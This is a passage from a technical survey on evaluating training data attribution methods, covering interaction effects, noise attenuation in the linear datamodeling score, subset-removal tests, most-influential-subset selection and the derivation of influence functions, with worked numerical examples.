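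Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, work out how large this error is in general. They assume that each example enters the subset independently with the same probability, and average the measurement over seeds. They then write it as a constant, plus a term for each example, a term for each pair, a term for each group of three, and so on. They choose the terms so that they are uncorrelated with one another. The best additive formula consists of the constant and the single-example terms, and its expected squared error is

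error = Σ *c*(*A*)², summed over all groups *A* of two or more examples

where *c*(*A*) is the coefficient of the term for group *A*. The two photographs have a single interaction term, with a coefficient of −1/4, so the error is 1/16. No attribution method can do better as long as the evaluator adds up its scores. A low LDS may therefore mean that the scores are bad, or that the query depends on interactions that no set of scores could express.

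Fitting a datamodel to find out which is the case can require training hundreds of thousands of networks. Saunshi and colleagues estimate the error with less computation. They train networks on pairs of overlapping subsets and measure how closely the outputs agree. As the overlap shrinks, the contribution of large interactions to this agreement falls faster than that of single examples, so they can infer how much the interactions matter from the shape of the decline. The number of networks required does not depend on the size of the dataset.

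They applied this to 1,000 test examples, using the margin. For almost half of them, the interactions accounted for less than a tenth of the mean squared margin. The additive fit was good when networks were confidently right or wrong, and much worse near the decision boundary. Dividing by the mean squared margin probably makes additivity look better than it is for the LDS. The mean squared margin includes the square of the average margin, so a query with a large average margin gets a small ratio almost automatically. The LDS depends only on the variation around that average, where interactions could still be important.

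Interactions can also make the effect of a group much larger than the sum of its members' scores. Suppose a model recognises a query only if its training data contains more than half of 20 related images, and each training subset includes each image with probability 0.75. A particular image makes a difference only if exactly ten of the other 19 are present, which happens about 2% of the time, so the best additive score is about 0.02 per image. The sum of ten such scores predicts that removing ten of the images from the full dataset lowers the probability of recognition by 0.2, but it actually falls from 1 to 0. Saunshi and colleagues use a threshold like this to show that the gap between the actual effect and the sum of the scores can grow exponentially with the size of the group.

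They suggest that real networks often look more additive than this because of the choice of measurement. If the probability of the correct answer follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of related images grows, the soft margin follows a straight line, and the scores add up exactly. Ilyas and colleagues had also used a margin. Rank correlation makes the choice of measurement matter less. The soft margin always rises with the probability, so with one model per subset, both put the subsets in the same order.

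In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) built a task in which interactions between groups of training data dominate. To answer a question, a transformer has to chain three relations, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. The training data comes in 24 groups, some of which teach the same relation. A group helps little without others that teach the remaining relations, and it is redundant if another group teaches the same relation.

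The researchers trained a separate transformer on each of many combinations of groups, then tried to predict the outcomes for new combinations. An additive datamodel fitted to 512 combinations had a normalised squared error of 0.687, where always predicting the average would give about 1. Fitting it to 1,024 combinations lowered the error only to 0.669, so the main problem was the additive form rather than a shortage of data. The researchers' own datamodels use tensor networks, which represent the table of outcomes for all 2²⁴ combinations as a product of small arrays. These datamodels can include interactions among many groups without a separate coefficient for each interaction. The best version reduced the error to 0.071.

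In a 12-group version of the task, the exact leave-one-out effects were all zero because another group always taught the missing relation. Even perfect estimates of these effects would be useless for choosing which groups to keep.

The gains were smaller in more ordinary settings. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open language model, on documents that associate sports with music. The additive datamodel explained 58% of the variance in new outcomes, and a single tensor network explained 67%. When they fine-tuned a news classifier, the additive datamodel estimated each group's average contribution almost as well as the best tensor network did.

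These experiments involve a few groups of documents, and interactions between single images in a set of 50,000 may be much weaker. Ilyas and colleagues tested their additive scores by removing sets of 10 to 1,280 CIFAR-10 images, chosen for their apparent importance to a query rather than at random. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.98, although this figure again pools different queries. Additivity seems to be a good approximation for CIFAR-10 margins but a bad one for tasks that require several separate pieces of knowledge.

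### Mistakes about the most influential examples

A score computed on random subsets gives little weight to any particular handful of examples. Suppose ten training examples each raise the margin on a query by 1, while the effects of the other 49,990 average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1. The ten are by far the most influential, but they account for only about 2% of the variance in the margin across random subsets. If a method scored all ten as zero and was exactly right about the rest, its predictions would have a correlation of about 0.99 with the true margins, but someone using it to find the cause of the model's answer would miss all ten.

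The test also rarely removes all ten examples together, which is what such a person would want to try. A random half of the data has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lacking all ten, so the chance that at least one of 100 subsets lacks them all is about 9%. Most subsets contain between three and seven of the ten.

Results on random subsets and on targeted removals can therefore disagree. Bae and colleagues found that SOURCE did not have the highest LDS on CIFAR-10 when they averaged scores over several models, but it was better than the other methods at finding images whose removal flipped a prediction.

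## Allowing for noise in the retrained models

The LDS compares a method's predictions with the average outcome of retraining on each subset, but no one can train enough models to know that average exactly. A reported score therefore reflects errors in the test as well as the method's accuracy. Vary and colleagues trace these errors to three sources. First, the measured outcomes still contain training noise because the number of seeds is limited. Second, the attribution scores are partly random, because they depend on which trained model the method uses and, for TRAK, on its random projections. Third, a Spearman correlation from a small number of subsets tends to be too low even when the outcomes are exact.

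All three usually push the score towards zero, so a method may be better than its LDS suggests.

### How training noise lowers the score

For a single query, write *F*(*S*) for the measurement on subset *S* averaged over all possible seeds, and *G*(*S*) for the method's prediction. An evaluator who trains *R* models on *S* sees only

observed(*S*) = *F*(*S*) + (1/*R*) Σ *ε*(*S*, *r*), summed over the *R* seeds

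where *ε*(*S*, *r*) is the amount by which the model with seed *r* differs from the average for that subset. Call the variance of *F* across subsets the signal, and the variance of *ε* the noise. Then

covariance(*G*, observed) = covariance(*G*, *F*)

variance(observed) = signal + noise/*R*

The covariance stays the same because the noise has nothing to do with the predictions. It raises the outcome as often on subsets with high predictions as on subsets with low ones. The variance does grow, and a Pearson correlation divides the covariance by both standard deviations, so

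observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/*R*), with λ = noise/signal

Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation, and Charles Spearman described it in 1904. Adding more subsets with one seed each makes the estimated correlation more precise but does not remove the attenuation.

To measure λ, Vary and colleagues trained 40 networks on each of 300 random halves of CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned 20 models on each of 400 halves of two text datasets. These were QNLI, where BERT decides whether a sentence answers a question, and WikiText-2, where GPT-2 predicts Wikipedia text. The median λ over queries was 3.43 for CIFAR-10, 0.19 for QNLI and 0.39 for WikiText-2, so on a typical CIFAR-10 query, changing the seed moves the margin more than changing which half of the images the network sees. A likely reason for the higher λ on CIFAR-10 is that its networks start from random parameters,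 while BERT and GPT-2 start from pretrained ones. Random starting parameters were the larger source of noise in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

With these values, a method whose true correlation is 0.50 would appear to have the following correlations:

| Task | λ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
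| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

A method that scores 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 on QNLI may therefore be equally accurate on both. Even a perfect method would score only 0.77 on CIFAR-10 with five seeds, or 0.48 with one.

Seed counts also differ between papers. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) used three seeds for each of 64 subsets, while Bae and colleagues used 20 on CIFAR-10. At CIFAR-10's noise level, using three seeds instead of 20 would lower the score in the table from 0.46 to 0.34 without any change in the method. Raw scores can't be compared across tasks or seed counts.

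### When noise changes the order of methods

If the evaluator tests two methods on the same query and the same retrained models, noise divides both correlations by the same number. The better method still scores higher on average, but by less. With one seed, a true gap of 0.05 on CIFAR-10 becomes 0.024. The random error from using a limited number of subsets does not shrink with the gap, so when the gap is small, the worse method can score higher by chance.

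Averaging over queries can reverse the order of two methods even without chance error, because λ differs between queries. Suppose noise halves every correlation on one query and does not affect another. Method A has true correlations of 0.80 on the noisy query and 0.40 on the quiet one, which average 0.60. Method B has 0.50 and 0.60, which average 0.55. The measured averages are 0.40 for A and 0.425 for B. A reversal can only happen if the methods do well on different queries and that difference is related to the noise. This seems less likely for two approximations of the same influence function than for, say, an influence function and embedding similarity.

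Comparisons between papers are riskier. On CIFAR-10, a method with a true correlation of 0.50 would score 0.39 with five seeds and so appear worse than a method with a true correlation of 0.45, which would score 0.42 with 20 seeds.

### Estimating the noise and subtracting it

An evaluator who trains at least two models on every subset can estimate the noise from how much they disagree. The algorithm from Vary and colleagues does this for one query at a time:

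1. For each subset, compute the mean and the variance of the measurement across seeds.
2. Average those variances over all subsets to estimate the noise.
3. Compute the variance of the means across subsets and subtract noise/*R*. The remainder estimates the signal.
4. Divide the covariance between the predictions and the means by the standard deviation of the predictions and by the square root of the signal.

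Suppose there are two seeds per subset, the variance between seeds averages 3.4, and the two-seed means have a variance of 2.7 across subsets. Noise contributes 3.4/2 = 1.7 to the variance of the means, which leaves a signal variance of 1.0. A raw correlation of 0.30 then becomes 0.30 × √(2.7/1.0), or 0.49. If the estimated signal variance is zero or negative, the algorithm returns zero.

The alternative is to reduce the noise by training more seeds. For a fixed budget of *N* trainings, however, more seeds per subset mean fewer subsets. The error of the uncorrected score is at most of the order of

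√(*R*/*N*) + λ/*R*

where the first term comes from having too few subsets and the second from attenuation. The best compromise raises *R* in proportion to *N*^(1/3), and the error bound then falls as *N*^(−1/3). With the correction, the evaluator can keep *R* fixed at two or more, and the bound falls as *N*^(−1/2). Cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many trainings without the correction and 100 times as many with it.

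These rates apply to large budgets and do not determine which approach is better for a small one. But the proof suggests how to divide the budget. The bound for the corrected score is proportional to (1 + λ/*R*)√(*R*/*N*), which is smallest when *R* is about equal to λ. This means three or four seeds per subset for CIFAR-10 and two, the minimum, for the text tasks. Any further training runs are better used on new subsets.

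In the experiments, the researchers scored EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer to make influence functions practical for large networks, and computed the reference score from separate seeds. As the budget grew, the uncorrected scores levelled off where the attenuation formula predicted, while the corrected scores kept improving. On CIFAR-10, a noticeable bias remained even with 20 seeds per subset, and correcting with only two seeds removed much of it.

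Published five-seed scores are attenuated by noise, so an evaluator has to divide a new method's corrected correlation by √(1 + λ/5) before comparing it with them. In the example above, this gives 0.38. Estimating the five-seed score this way from two seeds took 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer trainings than measuring it directly to the same accuracy. Training two models per subset instead of five accounts for a factor of 2.5, so the two-seed estimate needed slightly more subsets than direct measurement at the low end of that range and about half as many at the high end.

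As a safeguard, the researchers did not let the estimated signal fall below a quarter of the observed variance, so the correction can at most double a correlation. This is too little when λ/*R* is above 3, or when λ is above 6 with two seeds. CIFAR-10's median λ is 3.43, so some of its queries may well exceed this limit and remain partly attenuated.

### Randomness in the attribution scores

Attribution scores also vary with the network's random seed, and averaging them over an ensemble of *E* models reduces this noise. The algebra is the same as for training noise. If *c* is the ratio of noise to signal in the predictions, a method's correlation is approximately its value for an infinitely large ensemble divided by √(1 + *c*/*E*).

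Unlike training noise, which is a flaw in the test, randomness in the scores is a flaw in the attribution method and affects anyone who uses it. Someone who can compute scores from only one model should want to know how well those scores predict, randomness included. Removing this randomness from the LDS altogether would be misleading.

Estimating *c* is still useful for predicting how much a method would gain from more models. Vary and colleagues compute the LDS for a small ensemble of *K* models and forecast it for a larger one:

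forecast(*E*) = LDS(*K*) × √( (1 + *c*/*K*) / (1 + *c*/*E*) )

They estimate *c* by subtracting one model's predictions from another's, which cancels the signal and leaves only the noise. If *c* is 1 and two models give a correlation of 0.40, the forecast is 0.47 for ten models and 0.49 for an unlimited number. In their tests, forecasts from two models were within 0.008 of the measured LDS on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. The exception was TRAK on CIFAR-10 when each set of scores came from a single network. Those scores were so noisy that the forecast required five sets.

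This kind of noise can change how methods rank, because each method has its own *c*. Suppose method A would reach 0.50 with unlimited models and has a *c* of 0.2, while method B would reach 0.60 and has a *c* of 4. With one model each, A scores 0.46 and B scores 0.27, but with ten each, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.51. A fair comparison also has to count models in the same way for every method. In some of the experiments, each set of TRAK scores combined 20 networks, so an ensemble of ten sets needed 200 networks, compared with ten for EK-FAC.

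### Too few subsets

The usual formula for the Spearman correlation is biased in small samples. A subset's rank is the number of other subsets below it, plus one, and the formula multiplies its rank by prediction with its rank by outcome. Each product therefore combines comparisons with two other subsets, one on the prediction and one on the outcome. In a small sample, the same subset often serves for both, and those cases measure Kendall's τ instead. With *m* subsets and a true Spearman correlation of ρ, the average result is

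ρ + 3(τ − ρ)/(*m* + 1)

For weak correlations in roughly Gaussian data, τ is about two-thirds of ρ, so the result is too low by a fraction of about 1/(*m* + 1), which is 20% with four subsets, 3% with 32 and 1% with 100. With the usual 100 subsets, this bias matters much less than training noise, which lowers a five-seed score on CIFAR-10 by about 23%.

Vary and colleagues remove the bias with an estimator that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948:

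unbiased estimate = ( (*m* + 1) × sample Spearman − 3 × sample Kendall ) / (*m* − 2)

The worked example in the previous section had five subsets and a Spearman correlation of 0.70. The method put eight of the ten pairs of subsets in the right order, so Kendall's τ is 0.60 and the unbiased estimate is 0.80. Five subsets are still far too few to trust the result for one query. The correction is useful because an LDS averages over many queries, which reduces the random error but not the bias.

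With 2,000 CIFAR-10 queries and TRAK scores, the unbiased estimator had a typical error of 3.2% with only four subsets. With 32 subsets, it was as accurate as the ordinary formula with 96. These tests averaged 40 seeds per subset, so 32 subsets still required 1,280 trained networks. The researchers also measured the error against the score for all 300 subsets they had sampled from, which leaves out any error in that score. They repeated the test with five seeds on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and found similar gains for TRAK, EK-FAC and SOURCE.

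### Where the assumptions fail

For noise to leave the covariance unchanged, the retraining seeds must be independent of one another and of the randomness in the attribution scores. Using different seeds for each purpose usually ensures this. The WikiText-2 experiment, however, used the same 20 seeds for every subset. If a seed raises the measurement equally on all subsets, the shift does not affect a correlation across them, and the researchers subtract it before estimating the noise. But a seed may also affect similar subsets in similar ways. The proofs of the error rates assume independent subsets, so they do not cover this experiment.

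The attenuation formula doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions, but it applies to Pearson correlations, and the LDS uses Spearman. To convert between them, Vary and colleagues assume that predictions and average outcomes are jointly Gaussian across subsets, in which case

Spearman = (6/π) arcsin(Pearson/2)

A true Pearson correlation of 0.50 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.48. On CIFAR-10 with five seeds, these fall to 0.39 and 0.37.

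The data are not exactly Gaussian. CIFAR-10 had more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce, although averaging over seeds reduced the excess. Some departures remained after averaging on QNLI, and they grew on WikiText-2. The effect was small, since the gap between the two correlations stayed within 0.006 of the Gaussian prediction in all 220 settings. The conversion might do worse for a query whose outcome jumps between two values, such as an image the model recognises only when enough related images are in the training data.

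### A proposal to return to single removals

Noise in the LDS also affected the evaluation of a newer kind of influence function. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian. They let the parameters wander randomly around the trained model and record the loss on each training example and each query. If two losses tend to rise and fall together, the training example has a strong influence on the query. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 by repeating the whole procedure, including the retraining, with five different seeds. The scores of the new method, EK-FAC and gradient similarity were consistent within each run but varied substantially between runs. They concluded that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples.

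Other explanations are possible. Within a run, every method used the same trained model and the same retrained networks, so an unusual draw of either would shift every method's score. Testing one run's attribution scores on another run's retrained networks would help to show which was unusual. The networks retrained on subsets also had only one epoch of training, while the model being explained had eight. The paper's formula correlates predictions with outcomes across queries within each subset, instead of across subsets for each query. A method can do well on that test partly by predicting which queries are difficult, so the λ values above do not apply to that test.

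When Hoogland announced the method in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked why researchers don't use a better benchmark. The commenter suggested training 1,000 models, each with one example left out, because 1,000 exact answers should be better than a million approximate ones. With a fast training recipe for a small language model, this would take about 38 hours on eight graphics processors and cost roughly $1,000.

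Each answer would contain the full noise of a training run, so it would not be exact. With single removals on CIFAR-10, the signal variance is about 12,500 times smaller, as the previous section showed, so λ rises from 3.43 to about 43,000. With one model per removal, a perfect method would have an expected correlation of about 0.005, while the random error on a single query with 1,000 models is about 0.03. Averaging over many queries would reduce this error, but the evaluator would still have to tell methods apart on a scale from 0 to 0.005. Using the same seed for every model would control the noise, but the results would then describe one particular model instead of the average. *RL-IF* adopted the LDS for a similar reason, since removing one record of an agent's experience often had a negligible effect compared with the variation between training runs.

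The commenter also pointed out that the methods' scores rose and fell together across the five runs. A much better new method should therefore outscore the existing ones in a single run, and repeated runs are necessary only when the difference is small.

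## Testing by removing the highest-ranked examples

Someone investigating a wrong or dangerous answer usually wants a short list of the training examples behind it. The subset removal test evaluates such a list by deleting the examples that a method ranks highest for a query, retraining the model, and checking whether it now gets the query wrong.

Bae and colleagues ran the test as follows:

1. Train five models on the full dataset with different seeds, and choose 100 test points that all five classify correctly.
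2. For each test point, delete the *k* training examples with the highest scores, starting with the smallest of six preset values of *k*.
3. Retrain with three seeds and check whether the new models misclassify the test point on average.
4. Stop if they do. Otherwise, move to the next value of *k*.

The result for each *k* is the share of test points that flipped after at most *k* deletions. This takes up to 100 × 6 × 3 = 1,800 trainings per method. Methods cannot share the retrained models, because each method deletes different examples. Testing five methods and a random baseline on one task can therefore take 10,800 trainings, whereas the same 2,000 networks can be used to compute the CIFAR-10 LDS for every method.

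The baseline deletes random examples from the query's own class. Deleting enough cat images makes any network worse at recognising cats, so even a method that picked cat images at random would flip some predictions. The baseline also controls for the stopping rule, which gives each test point up to six chances to flip by luck. If seed noise alone flipped a borderline image's prediction 5% of the time, six independent attempts would flip it at least once about 26% of the time.

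Ilyas and colleagues used a finer version with eight sizes and 20 seeds per size, which takes up to 160 trainings per query instead of 18. Singla and colleagues (2023) used a bisection search to find the smallest number of deletions that flips the prediction. For example, if 512 deletions are enough, the search tries 256 next; otherwise it tries 768. About ten rounds can narrow 1,024 possible sizes to one. But bisection assumes that deleting more examples never reverses a flip, and a single noisy result can send the search in the wrong direction.

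Bae and colleagues ran their version on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, the text task RTE and RotatedMNIST. In RotatedMNIST, a network trains on handwritten digits at some rotations and then on digits at another. SOURCE was better than the other methods at finding examples whose removal flipped predictions. Its advantage was larger when the training set-up violated the assumptions of influence functions, as the two-stage training on RotatedMNIST does. Small gaps between methods are weak evidence with only 100 test points, since a flip rate of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

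### Why removal and the LDS can disagree

The set-up may partly explain why SOURCE did best on removal but not on the LDS for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9. On the LDS, SOURCE ranked first when each method used a single training run, but not when each averaged its scores over ten models. Bae and colleagues describe the methods as using single-run scores by default. If the removal test did too, the two results do not conflict.

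The two tests can disagree because the LDS depends on average effects over random subsets, while the removal test depends on the top of the ranking. In the earlier case of ten dominant training examples, a method that missed all ten could reach a correlation of about 0.99. A method that scored those ten correctly and gave every other example a zero would get the top ten exactly right but reach a correlation of only about 0.14.

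The removal test also suits influence functions better because it stays much closer to the full dataset. Deleting 100 images from CIFAR-10 leaves 99.8% of the data, while the usual LDS subsets contain half of it.

However, the removal test ignores negative scores and the order of the examples below the top *k*, and it does not compare the size of the predicted effect with the actual one. A deletion that lowers the margin from 5 to 0.1 counts as a failure, just like a deletion with no effect. Recording the margins as well as the flips would distinguish these cases without extra training.

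### Why the top individual scores can miss the most influential group

Deleting the top *k* examples assumes that those with the largest individual effects also form the most influential group. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that this assumption can fail even in linear regression, where individual effects can be computed exactly. They also criticise the LDS for assuming that effects add up. Their objection applies to the removal test too, because choosing examples by their individual scores also ignores interactions between them.

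Influence functions can get even a single removal wrong. In linear regression,

actual effect = influence estimate / (1 − *h*)

where *h* is the example's leverage, a number from 0 to 1 that describes how strongly the example pulls the fitted line towards itself. When *h* is 0.9, the influence function captures only a tenth of the effect. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, give an extreme case. They fitted a line to 1,000 points with a downward slope of about −1, plus one point at *x* = *y* = 1,000,000. The distant point pulled the slope up to nearly 1, and deleting it would restore a slope of nearly −1. But the line passed so close to that point that its error was almost zero, so it had a tiny influence score, and the influence function chose an ordinary point instead.

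Computing each single removal exactly solves that problem, but not the problem of groups. Hu and colleagues show that if the data contains *c* identical copies of an example, each with leverage *h*, then

effect of removing all *c* copies / effect of removing one = *c*(1 − *h*) / (1 − *ch*)

If two copies each have a leverage of 0.4, deleting both changes the prediction 6 times as much as deleting one, not twice as much, because either copy alone keeps the fitted line close to its original position. In other cases, deleting either of two examples can raise a prediction, but deleting both raises it less than deleting only the one with the larger effect.

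Huang and colleagues also built a less extreme case, with 1,000 points sloping downwards and a cluster of ten far to the right and higher up. The fitted slope was 0.52 with the cluster and −0.99 without it. The influence function and the exact single-removal effects each ranked a mixture of cluster points and ordinary ones in the top ten. Deleting either top ten left the slope positive.

Such failures matter because real conclusions can depend on a few examples. Huang and colleagues cite Broderick and colleagues (2020), who reversed the result of a microcredit trial of over 16,500 households by dropping 15 of them. Refitting the model without the households a method chooses can confirm such a reversal, but if the result holds, removing some other small group might still reverse it. Likewise, a low flip rate in the removal test may mean either that the method missed the important examples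 or that the prediction does not depend on any small group.

One remedy is to delete a single example, refit the model, recompute the scores and repeat. In the cluster case, this stepwise procedure found exactly the right ten points. Hu and colleagues found it also beat one-pass selection for linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network trained on MNIST. For neural networks, choosing 100 examples with an ensemble of five models would take 500 retrainings per query, so they had to use approximations.

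The stepwise procedure can also fail. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives a five-point example where the most influential single point is not in the most influential group of three. The procedure deletes that point first and cannot put it back. Huang and colleagues found no realistic dataset on which the version with exact effects failed, so such failures may be uncommon in tests of whether dropping under 1% of the data changes the sign of a slope.

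For some regression problems, Konrad and Kuschnig can find the best group exactly. When fitting a line through the origin, the contribution of a group *S* to the slope is

effect of *S* = *W*(*S*) / *G*(*S*)

where *W* is the sum of *x* × *error* over the group, and *G* is the sum of *x*² over the remaining examples. The numerator is the group's pull on the line, and the denominator is the curvature left after deleting it. Both are simple sums, but their ratio is not, which is why individual effects do not add up.

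Their algorithm starts with a guess η for the largest possible effect. It gives each example the score *x* × *error* + η*x*², selects the top *k*, and uses that group's actual effect as the next guess. Once the group stops changing, it is the best possible one. Checking every group of ten among 100 examples would take about 200 days at one microsecond per group. Neural networks have no such formula, so the removal test can compare methods with one another but not with the best possible group.

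Redundancy also causes problems when choosing which data to keep. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports an experiment that used ordinary influence scores to choose 500 to 5,000 training images from MNIST and FashionMNIST. Networks trained on these images did worse than networks trained on randomly chosen ones, because the selections left out whole classes. An image from a missing class is much more useful than another image from a well-covered class, but scores computed separately for each image do not reflect this.

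### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting influential examples

When fine-tuning a language model, a developer can also change the content of an influential example. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three changes to the same examples: deleting them, doubling their weight, and rewriting the response while keeping the instruction. The paper studies abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as which sports jersey is the most iconic.

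The researchers fine-tuned four open models with one to seven billion parameters on 64,000 examples. They used EK-FAC to estimate each example's effect on the log probability of abstaining responses to 300 separate questions. For each model, they selected the 1,600 examples with the highest scores, which should encourage abstention, and the 1,600 with the lowest, which should discourage it. They changed one set at a time, retrained the model with the data in the same order, and compared the results with those from making the same change to 1,600 random examples.

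If the influence estimates were right, deleting the highest-scoring examples would reduce abstention, and doubling their weight would increase it. Neither effect appeared reliably. Both changes often did no better than the same change to random examples, and some moved abstention in the wrong direction. Trying other weights, or changing 800 or 3,200 examples instead, did not produce a consistent pattern.

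Rewriting the selected responses as abstentions had much larger effects. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model then abstained.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
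| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting the selected examples beat rewriting random ones by 2 to 16 percentage points. Some of the extra abstentions were mistakes. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68% after the researchers rewrote the lowest-scoring examples.

Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. On the harmful prompts of the WildJailbreak benchmark, the unchanged model had a safety score of 0.792. Deleting the highest-scoring examples and deleting the lowest-scoring ones both gave 0.784, although they should have had opposite effects. Deleting random examples gave 0.763, so neither result stood out from the effect of losing 1,600 examples at random. Replacing the highest-scoring responses with refusals raised the safety score to 0.880, compared with 0.795 for random examples.

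The rewriting results show that influence functions can find training examples for which a different response would change the model's behaviour. This is useful, but it isn't evidence that influence functions predict the effect of removing an example. They estimate the effect of changing an example's weight, whereas rewriting the response changes the example's gradient. Even the sign of the score mattered little, since rewriting examples from either end of the ranking as abstentions made abstention more common.

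Deletion comes much closer to testing the counterfactual, but its weak results have several possible explanations. The scores may be wrong, or the remaining 62,400 examples may teach the same behaviour. The results may also be weak because the researchers computed influence on the log probability of short abstaining sentences, but counted abstentions in the answers the model generated. Measuring the same log probability after deletion would show how much this mismatch matters.

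Deletion has worked better when a small, distinct part of the data taught the behaviour, as in the backdoor experiment by Li and colleagues.

### Why finding mislabelled data is weaker evidence

Researchers also test attribution methods on practical tasks such as finding mislabelled data. They flip some training labels, then check whether a method ranks the altered examples as harmful. This takes much less compute than a removal test because it doesn't require retraining on altered datasets.

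But influence depends on the query as well as the training example, while whether a label is wrong depends only on the example. A truck labelled "cat" might lower the margin on other trucks and have no effect on a photograph of a deer. An accurate method should then score it near zero for the deer, despite the wrong label. Mislabelled examples also tend to be unusual, so a score that measured only unusualness could find many of them without predicting the effect of removing any.

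Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, computed scores on untrained networks with random parameters. They flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 1,000 examples, and influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all detected the flipped examples better than chance. The same methods also had an LDS above zero on untrained networks, so the scores contained some counterfactual information. But because these networks had learned nothing from the data, better-than-chance detection does not show that a method has captured how a particular trained model depends on its data.

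Testing attribution scores by using them to choose training data has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the 60% of training examples that TRAK scored highest. Data chosen using scores from the model before fine-tuning worked about as well as data chosen using scores from the fine-tuned model, and both worked better than randomly chosen data.

Bae and colleagues note that TracIn has done well at finding mislabelled data and choosing fine-tuning data, although it is unclear how its scores relate to the effect of retraining. They also doubt that better counterfactual predictions would necessarily improve results on such tasks. Fact tracing is also an unreliable test of counterfactual prediction, since the documents that state a fact may not be the ones the model learned it from.

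## Making predictions with influence functions

At the minimum of the training loss, the gradient is zero. If an example's weight changes, the minimum moves to where the gradient is zero again. An influence function uses calculus to find the direction and size of that move.

### Deriving the formula

Let *J*(*θ*) be the average training loss over *N* examples for a model with parameters *θ*, and let *L*(*z*, *θ*) be the loss on example *z*. Changing the weight of *z* gives the objective

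*J*(*θ*) + (ε/*N*) *L*(*z*, *θ*)

where ε = 0 is the original training set and ε = −1 removes *z*. Write *θ*(ε) for the parameters that minimise this objective. The derivation has five steps:

1. Set the gradient at the minimum to zero: ∇*J*(*θ*(ε)) + (ε/*N*) ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*(ε)) = 0. This assumes that a minimum exists, that there is only one, and that training reached it.
2. Differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to zero: *H* *θ*′(0) + (1/*N*) ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*) = 0, where *H* is the Hessian of *J*. The loss must have second derivatives.
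3. Solve for the parameter change: *θ*′(0) = −(1/*N*) *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*). The Hessian must be invertible, so no direction can have zero curvature.
4. Apply the chain rule. The measurement *f* on query *q* changes at the rate ∇*f*(*q*, *θ*)ᵀ *θ*′(0).
5. Extend this rate in a straight line from ε = 0 to ε = −1. The change must be small enough for the rate to stay almost constant along the way.

With inclusion-positive signs, the result is

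effect of *z* on *q* ≈ −(1/*N*) ∇*f*(*q*, *θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

Bae, Lin and colleagues leave out the minus sign because they score removal. They also drop the factor 1/*N*, which does not affect rankings.

A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum and an invertible Hessian, so we only still need to check whether training converged and whether the change is small.

A simple example is fitting a single number to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, with half the squared distance as the loss. The minimum is at the mean, 4, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient on the last example is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing it moves the fitted number by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. The mean of the other three is 2. Every other assumption holds exactly, so the whole error comes from the straight-line approximation in step 5. In general, removing *k* of *N* examples moves a mean by *N*/(*N* − *k*)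 times the predicted amount. That factor is 1.33 here, but only 1.00002 when removing one example out of 50,000.

### Tests where the assumptions hold

Bae, Lin and colleagues measured the LDS of influence functions on two models that meet the method's assumptions: a linear regression on the Concrete dataset, which is about the strength of concrete, and a logistic regression on a diabetes dataset. They solved both to the exact optimum on the full data and on each subset. The LDS was high at every sampling ratio. It rose as the subsets left out fewer examples and was still high when they left out only one.

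When a model is trained to an exact optimum, the result does not depend on a seed. The only remaining error comes from the linear approximation, and it shrinks as fewer examples are removed. In neural networks, single removals are harder to predict because seed noise hides their effect. Convergence matters even for linear models. When the researchers stopped training both regressions after three epochs, influence functions did worse than SOURCE, and the gap narrowed with further training.

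The effect of removing a large group is harder to predict because the change is no longer small. Removing half the data moves the mean in the example above exactly twice as far as predicted. But the factor is the same for every subset of that size, so the predictions still rank the subsets perfectly and the LDS is 1. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang et al., 2019) similarly found that, on real datasets, the predicted effects of removing groups correlated well with the actual effects, even when the predictions were far off in size. It also showed theoretically that this correlation need not hold in general. For example, it can fail when high-leverage examples are repeated, as in the previous section.

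### Approximations for neural networks

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. The MNIST network that Bae, Lin and colleagues used has about 560,000 parameters, so its Hessian has over 300 billion entries and would take up more than a terabyte at four bytes per entry. GPT-2 has about 120 million parameters, and its Hessian would take up 58 petabytes.

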